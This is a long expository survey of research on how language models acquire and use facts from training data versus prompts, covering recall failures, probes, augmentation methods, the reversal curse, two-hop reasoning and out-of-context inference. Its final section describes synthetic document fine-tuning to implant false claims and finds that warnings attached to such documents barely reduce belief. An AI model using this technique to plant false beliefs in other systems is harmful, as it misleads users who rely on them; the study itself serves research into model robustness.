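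Training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on a specialist subject lowered its closed-book score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, from 65.0 to 44.0 percent. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. This fits the idea that the model still stored the facts but was less able to recall them, but the multiple-choice tests covered different facts, so they can't show that the model still had the ones it failed to state.

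### Answers that a model has but does not give

Passing an encoding task does not fully prove that a fact is stored, because the passage may help the model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess from the context. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller hint, only the first token of the correct answer, and directly tested how much it revealed about the answer. In 16 open-weight models, letting the model continue from that token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long.

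The name refers to the experience of being unable to think of a word until someone supplies its first sound. But a first token can greatly narrow down the answer, so a model might complete "Bob" correctly without having learned anything about the band. Sok and colleagues therefore also gave the models wrong first tokens, matched to the right ones by type of answer and by how likely the model was to choose them. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently than the wrong ones, which suggests that they recognised them. They rarely produced the right beginnings without help, because they gave other, wrong beginnings a higher probability.

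Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored answers inside the model. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one, and the score K is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. The ranking can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a probe that reads its activations. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than any ranking based on outputs, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

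One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, "Volvo" about 1 percent and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The researchers paired each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking by probability put the right answer first in three pairs, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K was 1.

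The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best ranking based on outputs, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

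Another wording might have brought out some of the answers missing from the 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question because testing more would have taken too many resources. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall such facts if the prompt is closer to the text it learned them from.

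## Training on invented documents: when recited facts become usable

Calderon and colleagues measured how often models fail to recall Wikipedia facts, but they could not control how often, or in what wordings, those facts appeared in the training data. Researchers can control both by training a model on invented documents, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did. Using invented documents also rules out answers from earlier training. Other researchers use them to implant false claims in a model.

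### A hundred thousand fictional lives

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six facts: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. The city of work is always where the employer has its headquarters. The program drew the other five facts at random, so a person's university gives no clue to their employer.

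The program then turned each person's facts into a six-sentence biography, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography is about Anya Briar Forger, who was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, the facts always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

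The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on the biographies alone, going through them 540 times.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same six questions about the other half.

The fine-tuning teaches the model what the questions look like and how to answer them. It contains nothing about the people in the final test, so the model has to get correct answers about them from their biographies.

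After the first step, the model could predict the first token of a fact more than 99 percent of the time when given the biography's text up to that point. After the second step, it could also answer nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning data, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about everyone else. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, it had encoded the facts about those other people but could not recall them.

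A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, failed in the same way. To check whether fine-tuning had damaged what the model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. Accuracy improved only slightly.

### Where the model stores the fact

Allen-Zhu and Li remedied this with *augmentation*, which means training on several rewritten versions of the same content instead of one. They added no new facts to the biographies and kept the model and training settings the same.

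| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

When the sentences always come in the same order, the model has already read Forger's name, birthday, home town, university and subject by the time it has to predict her employer. It can lower the loss by linking "Meta" to any combination of these. For example, it may learn that the person born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta. This is enough to continue the biography, but it may not be enough to answer the question, which includes only her name.

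If the order of the sentences varies, the one about her employer sometimes comes first. The model then has to predict the employer from her name alone, so it has to link the two.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with probes. They ran biographies through the trained model and used a probe to predict each fact from the activations at various points in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe's predictions of the employer were hardly better than guesses until the words immediately before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right from the start, when the model had read only the person's name.

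Two other results fit the explanation. The model trained on single biographies did best on birth dates, the fact that always came straight after the name, and got 33 percent of them right. In another version of the data, the sentences came in three pairs. The order of the pairs varied but the order within each pair did not, so the university, for example, always came before the subject. Probes predicted the subject much better after the model had read the university, even though the two facts were unrelated.

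The Orsel notice has the same weakness. It mentions Tomas Reyk only after "from 2021 to 2024", so a model could learn to predict his name after those dates without linking him to Mira Dahl. A second version that began "Dahl took over from Tomas Reyk" would make that harder.

### Learning from a few hundred real documents

Many organisations have a small set of documents that matter to them but that the web barely mentions. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) developed EntiGraph, a method for such collections. A language model lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then takes two or three entities at a time and, with the document in its prompt, writes a text about how they are related.

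They applied EntiGraph to 265 articles and short books, using GPT-4 Turbo to expand 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the result and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions. The test was closed-book, so the questions included the title and author. Without them, a question such as "What does the author think?" would not identify the text it was about.

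| Model | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph texts | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

For the open-book scores, search software gave the Llama models relevant passages, while GPT-4 received the whole document. Training on EntiGraph texts raised Llama's closed-book score by 16.7 points, 80 percent of its gain from having the passages. But Llama 3 8B's poor reading comprehension limited the gain from the passages. GPT-4's open-book score shows that the documents support far more correct answers than either Llama model gave.

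Yang and colleagues compared EntiGraph with two simpler methods. Training on the original documents made the model slightly worse, perhaps because repeating a narrow set of texts so often harmed its general English. Training on paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly than with EntiGraph as text was added, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases.

It may seem odd that rewriting helps at all, since it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model in which a document states relations between some pairs of entities, and training memorises exactly the pairs it is shown. If one passage relates A to B and another relates B to C, a model trained on the document knows those two relations but not the one between A and C. In each round of augmentation, the writer picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations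 connects them, it writes the connection out. After t rounds, the share of pairs that the trained model knows is roughly

p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs that the document states, and C is the further share that can be filled in through chains. Some pairs are easier to fill in than others, so μₖ is the proportion of pairs that have a chance aₖ of being filled in in any one round. Progress slows as the easy pairs are filled in, and the total levels off at p + C because rewriting can't supply a relation that doesn't follow from the document. The formula closely fits the measured accuracy, though a formula with this many adjustable terms can fit many rising curves.

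In this account, the model that writes the training text does all the reasoning. For example, GPT-4 might be prompted to relate Mira Dahl to the port in the Orsel notice, and might write that Dahl must have closed it in May 2022. A model trained on that text could answer the inference question just by recalling the sentence.

### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study the document, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing analogies or quizzing itself. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the resulting texts become training data. In one version, the instructions also describe the kind of test the model will face, such as a trivia competition.

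They tested the method on 3,449 short questions about obscure facts from SimpleQA, choosing those with an answer in Wikipedia. The training documents were the Wikipedia articles for these questions. They also used FinanceBench, whose questions about companies' financial filings range from simple lookup to calculation and reasoning. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

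| Training | SimpleQA subset | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, test not described | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
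| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On the SimpleQA questions, Active Reading reached 66 percent accuracy, compared with 16 percent for plain repetition. This matched the untrained model's open-book score, partly because a small model makes poor use of an article in its prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model given the article got 90.6 percent. On the financial filings, open-book answering was still much more accurate than Active Reading.

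The model had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia before, so some of the improvement may come from easier recall of facts it had already encoded. An experiment with invented articles could separate this effect from learning new facts.

The 66 percent accuracy also depends on limiting training to the relevant articles, about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many other articles, accuracy fell substantially. The wrong answers were often near misses. Asked who won a certain engineering award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who, according to the same article, had won it in a different year. A higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) and more ordinary text in the mixture restored the lost accuracy. Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model scored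 23.5 percent on all of SimpleQA, up from 7.3 percent.

All these methods need a lot of generated text. *SPA* (2026), which compares several of them, found that five rewritings per passage were too few. With five, a model answered 58.2 percent of questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, and it did better with 27.

### From simple facts to complex documents

Unlike an employer or a birth date, the argument of a court ruling doesn't fit in one short phrase. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 12 computer science papers, 12 rulings by US appeal courts and 12 medical case reports. The documents are real, but all appeared after the cutoff date of the OLMo 2 models' training data, and the researchers checked that the data didn't contain them.

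Unlike paraphrases, *auxiliary views* explain the same content in a different way and for a different purpose. For each document, GPT-5 mini wrote a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers in the style of an online forum. Every version of the training contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so versions with auxiliary views repeated the originals and paraphrases less often.

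In the test closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed the original training of OLMo 2 7B from a saved point and included the new texts in each of the next 100 steps. They measured accuracy on factual questions, which ask for something the document states, and inference questions, which require combining facts, both multiple-choice. They also measured the log probability the model gave to phrases from the documents in sentences that closely follow the original wording. A log probability nearer zero is better.

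| Texts about the documents | Factual questions | Inference questions | Log probability of the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

In the last row, the model that had never seen the original documents assigned their phrases, on average, about a seventh of the probability that the model trained on them did. Yet it answered more questions correctly, including factual ones. As with the biographies, learning the wording did not ensure that a model learned the content in a usable form.

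The gains are modest, though. After 100 steps, the best model still got more than half of the factual questions wrong. There were only 322 inference questions, so the 9-point lead over paraphrasing is about 30 questions. In the researchers' other experiments, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, hardly benefited from auxiliary views, and larger models benefited more.

Paraphrasing had almost no effect in this test, which seems to contradict the results with biographies. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. With small batches, a model trained repeatedly on the same document starts to overfit after about 20 exposures, fitting the exact text at the expense of everything else, and paraphrases delay this. Large batches also delay it because they contain more unrelated text, so paraphrases add little.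 Allen-Zhu and Li used small batches, so their jump from 9.7 to 96.6 percent is a poor guide to how much paraphrasing would help when pretraining a large model.

The strength of the model that writes the auxiliary views seems to matter much less. Lee and colleagues tried 11 models as writers, and factual accuracy stayed between 38.5 and 40.5 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for paraphrases. Lin and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly less from a 70-billion-parameter model's texts than from its own. These results make it less likely that the trained models simply absorbed a stronger model's knowledge.

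### Does augmentation give away the questions?

If a rewritten version of a document says that Tomas Reyk's successor was Mira Dahl, the reversed question about Orsel is no longer reversed for a model trained on that version. Someone who rewrites a document in enough ways will eventually write something close to each test question, so a sceptic could say that augmentation only prepares the model for the test.

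In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) wrote facts about a user into a memory table inside a small language model. The model looks up entries in the table by the last few tokens of the text, so a fact written under "My favorite spice is" comes up when a prompt ends that way. Li stored four facts under one phrasing each and tested five phrasings of each fact. The model's top prediction was right for 10 of the 20 phrasings.

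Those 20 include the four phrasings Li used to store the facts. Six of the 16 new ones worked. "My GP is Dr." produced the doctor's name, but after "I love the spice", about 1,400 other tokens ranked above the right one. Storing each fact under all five phrasings made all 20 work, but this is unsurprising because it left no new phrasings to test.

Ordinary training has no such table and spreads a fact over many weights, so it could generalise better, and the biographies are good evidence that it does. The rewritten versions contained no questions. The model trained on single biographies and the model trained on multiple biographies also saw the same questions in fine-tuning, so the question forms alone can't explain why only one succeeded.

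Allen-Zhu and Li also tried including one biography of each person in the original training, mixed with questions about half of the people. The model then correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half. They compare the model to a pupil who studies from past exam papers, because it first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

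Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with "celebrities" is harder for the sceptic to explain. They added another 100,000 people, with five varied biographies each, to the training data and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Their biographies had not changed, so rewriting could not have given away the answers. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to link facts to names, and did the same for everyone. Using a general collection of Wikipedia articles and books instead of the celebrity biographies did not help, so the added texts must be similar to the original ones.

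The studies of real documents point the same way:

- Yang and colleagues also trained a model on generated questions and answers about their articles. EntiGraph texts, which are not in question form, eventually led to similar accuracy.
- Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions to see whether the generated texts contained the answers. Generated questions and answers contained them most often, but Active Reading produced better results.
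- Lee and colleagues found that textbook chapters and blog posts helped about as much as forum-style questions and answers. The auxiliary views also contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did.
- *KItCAT* (2026) improved learning by corrupting some of the input during training, which supplies no new question forms. Combining this with paraphrases worked best.

The cleanest test would keep a whole type of question out of training. For example, a tester could write every version of a biography so that it goes from the person to the facts, then ask the model which person has a given birthday and employer. All six of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions start from the name, and shuffling the sentences strengthens the link from the name to the facts, so their results don't show whether the learning extends to other types of question.

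Other studies did test models on tasks unlike their training texts. Yang and colleagues asked for closed-book summaries of the articles. When they requested more detail, the model trained on EntiGraph texts included more of the important points with few extra errors, while the model trained on the original articles mostly added false claims. Lee and colleagues' inference questions also went beyond what the documents state, although a textbook chapter may have stated some of the inferences.

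FinanceBench best measures how much is lost on harder questions. On questions that only ask for a piece of information, Active Reading without a description of the test produced 77 percent of the improvement the model got from having the document in its prompt. On the full set, which includes calculation and reasoning, it produced 54 percent.

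## Inferences from documents in training and in the prompt compared

Augmentation helps partly because the rewriting model draws inferences and writes them down. Without augmentation, the trained model has to draw them itself. To test how well it does this, researchers have given models the same sentences in training and in the prompt, and asked about conclusions that no single training document states.

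### Reversed facts

The fourth Orsel question, which starts from Reyk and asks for Dahl, is a small version of a test in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a unique description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The training sentences always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts hold in either direction. Each fact had 30 wordings per order, for 3,600 sentences in all. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked it about the first two groups in new wordings.

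| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50 percent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

A model can fail such a question and still give the right name a higher probability than other names, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference at any model size, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. This is worse than the recall failures in Calderon and colleagues' study, where the fact was in the weights and the model could often recall it by thinking. Here the training seems to have left no usable link from the description back to the name.

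The same failure occurs with instructions. Llama models fine-tuned on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80 percent of the time on new examples. When the instructions gave the answer before the question, the models followed them less than 7 percent of the time. A developer who trains a model on written rules therefore has reason to consider the word order of each rule.

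One possible cause is the training loss. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the description more likely after the name, but does not reward making the name more likely after the description. Berglund and colleagues offer this explanation only as a sketch, but changing the training objective does change the result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions.

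It is less clear how much this matters for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. Web pages presumably tend to mention the famous person first, which could explain the gap. But the researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. Well-documented facts probably appear in both orders in the training data, which would explain why the gap on Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts was so much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare.

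When the sentence was in the prompt, even the smallest version of GPT-3 reversed it 97 to 100 percent of the time. But this test was very easy, because the prompt contained only that sentence and three worked examples, so the model could answer by copying the other half of the sentence.

The Orsel notice is arranged about as badly as possible for a reversed question, because Mira Dahl's name opens it and never appears again. A model trained only on the notice therefore never has to predict her name from anything else in it. On this evidence, such a model might name Reyk when asked about Dahl, but it would not name Dahl when asked about Reyk.

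### The same facts by both routes

A fairer comparison puts the whole training set in the prompt, so that the model has to find the relevant sentence as well as reverse it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset and several datasets of their own, and scored the model by which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

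On the celebrity questions, the model was almost perfect when its prompt contained all the sentences. After fine-tuning on them, it scored close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from picking one of the four names at random. The fine-tuned model always chose names that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question was. A bias this strong could hide a weak link in the reverse direction, so the near-zero score slightly exaggerates how little the model had learned.

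The gap was smaller in the other sets. One had a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another had 69 pairs of statements from which a third statement follows. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance here, perhaps because some valid conclusions also sound like a natural continuation, but putting the statements in the prompt worked much better.

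The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in about 2,200 short articles, with made-up words in place of the real ones. A "grud" is a dog, an "abme" is a mammal and "rony" means warm-blooded. The articles state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and the model has to work out that gruds are rony. The model again did better with the articles in its prompt than when fine-tuned on them, but the fine-tuned model got some reversals right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped it do so. For example, the fact that eagles have wings could help a model connect eagles with birds, even if it only ever saw "birds include eagles". With either method, the model did badly on categories about which the articles stated a single fact.

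In the largest sets, the prompt and the training data did not contain exactly the same text. Long prompts confused the model, so the researchers put only one in eight of the documents in the prompt, relying on the overlap among them. They also tested only one model, mostly on nonsense words. In a preliminary check, replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense made the model worse at using the prompt, so the prompt's advantage may be larger with ordinary text.

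They then used the inferences a model makes from its prompt to improve fine-tuning. They gave a model single sentences in its prompt and had it write rephrasings and reversals of each. They also put the whole training set in its prompt and had it take one document at a time and write out what followed from that document and the rest. Fine-tuning on the original texts plus these additions worked much better than fine-tuning on the originals alone, and in many cases better than putting the originals in the prompt.

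Someone training a model on the Orsel notice could first put the notice in a prompt, have the model write the reversed sentence about Reyk's successor, and train on that sentence as well. The usual objection to augmentation is that the reversed questions then match the order of a sentence in the training data, but this hardly matters to a developer who only needs a model that can answer them.

### Facts spread over several documents

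News about one event, or decisions about one project, usually reach a model in many separate texts. In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse models answer questions when the facts are split up this way. They generated 1,800 very short stories from templates. In one, Tom goes fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing again on Saturday, and the question is how many times he went fishing. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories cut into single sentences, each a separate document with a title such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3". Both copies also trained on sample questions and answers about other stories.

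To answer, a model had to recite the whole story and then draw the conclusion, and one wrong sentence made the answer wrong. In all three families of models, the copies trained on separate sentences did much worse than the others, nearly always because they recited the story incorrectly. Their incorrect recitations were full of invented events, although they had made almost no such errors on the material they trained on. When they recited a story correctly, they reasoned about it as well as the others did, for example when counting two fishing trips.

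The models had at most 3 billion parameters. Prato and colleagues estimated that a model would need 172 billion parameters to do as well on separate sentences as one with 80 million did on whole stories, but that estimate extends a trend in small models far beyond the sizes tested.

A later experiment suggests that size is only part of the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025), each fictional diarist wrote one to eight numbered entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The model then had to recite all of one diarist's entries in order. Only a perfect answer counted, so the model failed if it stopped early or made up an extra entry. The training data included the full answer for 90 percent of the diarists so that the model could learn the task.

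With 32,000 diarists, OPT with 125 million parameters answered 91.9 percent of the questions about other diarists perfectly. Pythia, with 70 million, managed 21.6 percent, and the smallest Flan-T5 managed 13.1 percent. Models that were too small, or had trained on too few diarists, recited a seemingly random number of entries. Larger ones stopped after the right number and did no worse with eight entries than with one. Merging each person's entries into one document improved every model and made Flan-T5 almost perfect, so its difficulty was specifically in gathering entries from separate documents.

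OPT's result is striking because models more than 20 times its size struggled on EpiK-Eval. The diary task is simpler in some ways, since the entries are numbered and the question is always the same. It also came with far more worked examples. Given many examples, models may be able to learn the general skill of collecting scattered information, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned from the "celebrities" how to link facts to names. Pythia did better (45.5 percent) when the researchers started it from random weights, so what it had learned earlier hurt its performance.

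None of the six Orsel questions tests this, because the notice is a single document. "List every closure of the port" would test it if each closure had its own notice.

### Two-step questions

Some questions need two facts in sequence. To say who is married to the performer of "Imagine", a model has to identify John Lennon and then his spouse. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they want to know whether a model can answer it immediately, without first writing "John Lennon".

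Famous examples are a poor test of inference because the training data may already contain the answer. To avoid this, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples for *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. For example, one training text says that Russ is married to Hay, and a separate one says that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, both with and without the intermediate step. The test used the other 243 couples.

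The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they could reason before answering. Without that reasoning, they did no better than chance. The researchers could also measure the loss for the two open models, which gave the right city no higher probability than a random one. The results depended on how the model had been given the two facts.

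| Where the two facts came from | Two-step answers without thinking |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate training documents | Chance |
| Two invented facts in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Two invented facts in the prompt, among 20 irrelevant ones | Better than chance |
| One invented fact from fine-tuning, one real fact from earlier training | About 20% correct |

The last row comes from questions about fictional people whose favourite things are real. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, the model had to say who created it. It recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. If recall of one is independent of recall of the other, it could recall both facts for roughly 64 percent of questions, and it combined them in just under a third of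 those cases.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the intermediate name. While learning that Russ is married to Hay, a model learns to produce "Hay" as an output. While learning where Hay was born, it learns to look up a city when "Hay" is an input. To answer in one go, the model's later layers must use the name in the internal form that earlier layers produced as an output, and that form may be unsuitable as an input. Thinking avoids this because the model writes the name down and then reads it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies that fit this account, in which a model found the intermediate name correctly but its later layers often did not use it. The account doesn't explain why one real fact is enough to help, a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Forcing the model to store facts about marriages in earlier layers than facts about birthplaces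 made no difference.

Putting both facts in one document may help simply because Russ and Showing then occur in the same text, so the model can link them directly and skip Hay. Because of the reversal curse, this works only if the person in the question appears before the answer in the text.

This makes it harder to answer the fifth Orsel question, which asks who closed the port on 9 May 2022. One notice contains all the necessary sentences, but the answer comes before the date. A model trained on the notice would probably have to reason before answering. If it can recite the notice while reasoning, the inference becomes easy, because the text is then in its context as if it had been given in the prompt.

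Without chain-of-thought reasoning, the best models now combine well-known facts much more often than their predecessors did. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. He chose combinations of facts that a model was unlikely to have read together, and for which guessing a common answer would rarely work.

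| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Claude and Gemini were obtained with filler after the question (the numbers from 1 to 300), which improved them. Without it, Gemini's two-step score was 46 percent. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's thinking directly, so he counted any answer that came with thinking as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that some thinking went undetected.

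Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, used a set of 24 prompts and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five steps without writing out its reasoning first, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One prompt started from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The models had to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 percent of the time.

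Facts about airports and elements appear often in training data and in many contexts. A fact from one newly added handbook is more like Russ's marriage, so these scores don't guarantee that even Astra could use it as an intermediate step in an inference.

Some two-step questions remain hard even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, gave models a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent. The best models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. However, Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier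 model, answered Greenblatt's two-step and three-step questions perfectly when its prompt included lookup tables for each step and repeated the question and tables.

### Rules that no document states

In all these comparisons, putting the documents in the prompt worked at least as well as ordinary training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found tasks on which training worked better. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction between a place called City 50337 and known cities such as Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and they added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

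City 50337 was Paris, though no training text identified it. When asked to name a hidden city, models were right 56 percent of the time on average across five cities, without reasoning before they answered and with none of the distances in the prompt. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked what people there commonly eat, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right dish a probability of 57 percent.

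Other tasks had different hidden rules. Models trained on individual input-output pairs from a function, named only by a random string of letters, could often write its definition, such as "add 14", and could work backwards from an output to an input. Models trained on the results of individual coin tosses gave some sign of having learned how biased the coin was. No single document could have revealed the bias, because distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time takes at least 122 tosses. The models were unreliable on harder rules, especially when the training data mixed two functions without naming either.

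GPT-3.5 did worse on every task with up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt than after training, and it essentially failed the task about cities. The comparison favours training, because training used thousands of examples and the researchers did not let the model reason about the examples in its prompt before answering. But going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped, so the number of examples was probably not the main problem. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt, and a current model that could reason before answering would presumably identify Paris from a few distances.

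The loss may again explain why models inferred the identity of a city from scattered texts but couldn't work out where Russ's wife was born. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can predict thousands of distances better, and training rewards the inference every time. Knowing where Russ's wife was born doesn't help the model predict either of the documents that imply it. Prato and colleagues explain models' failures on EpiK-Eval in the same way. If one document doesn't help to predict another, training does little to teach the model how they are related.

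Familiarity also seems to matter. Before the experiment began, the model already had many connections to Paris, adding 14 and Scala, but almost none to Hay and Showing. Treutlein and colleagues similarly argue that their models could reverse functions despite the reversal curse because the functions were simple and the models had already learned to invert them.

Suppose that, instead of the notice, a model's training data contained several hundred records of port closures at Orsel, each signed by the harbour master of the time. The rule that only the harbour master may close the port would help the model predict every signature, so it might well learn the rule even though no record states it. If a signature were missing from one record, working out who closed the port that day would help the model's predictions much less.

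### Documents that deny their own claims

The last Orsel question is whether somebody sold the lighthouse. The notice mentions the sale only to deny it, and a reader with the notice in front of them is unlikely to get this wrong. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues showed that training a model on a denial can lead it to treat the denied claim as true, an effect they call Negation Neglect.

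Mayne and colleagues made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated a varied set of documents that treated it as true. Researchers train models on such documents to implant a belief, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Mayne and colleagues then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was entirely fabricated and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

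The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on each claim. They measured belief with 50 questions per claim, including some designed to detect whether a model repeated the claim without relying on it.

| What the model had received | Average belief in the six claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| The documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
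| The documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

In training, the warnings lowered belief by less than 4 points. Repeating them around every sentence made little difference. The same model mostly rejected the claims when the documents and warnings were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings. The warnings also had little effect when Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model were trained on the documents.

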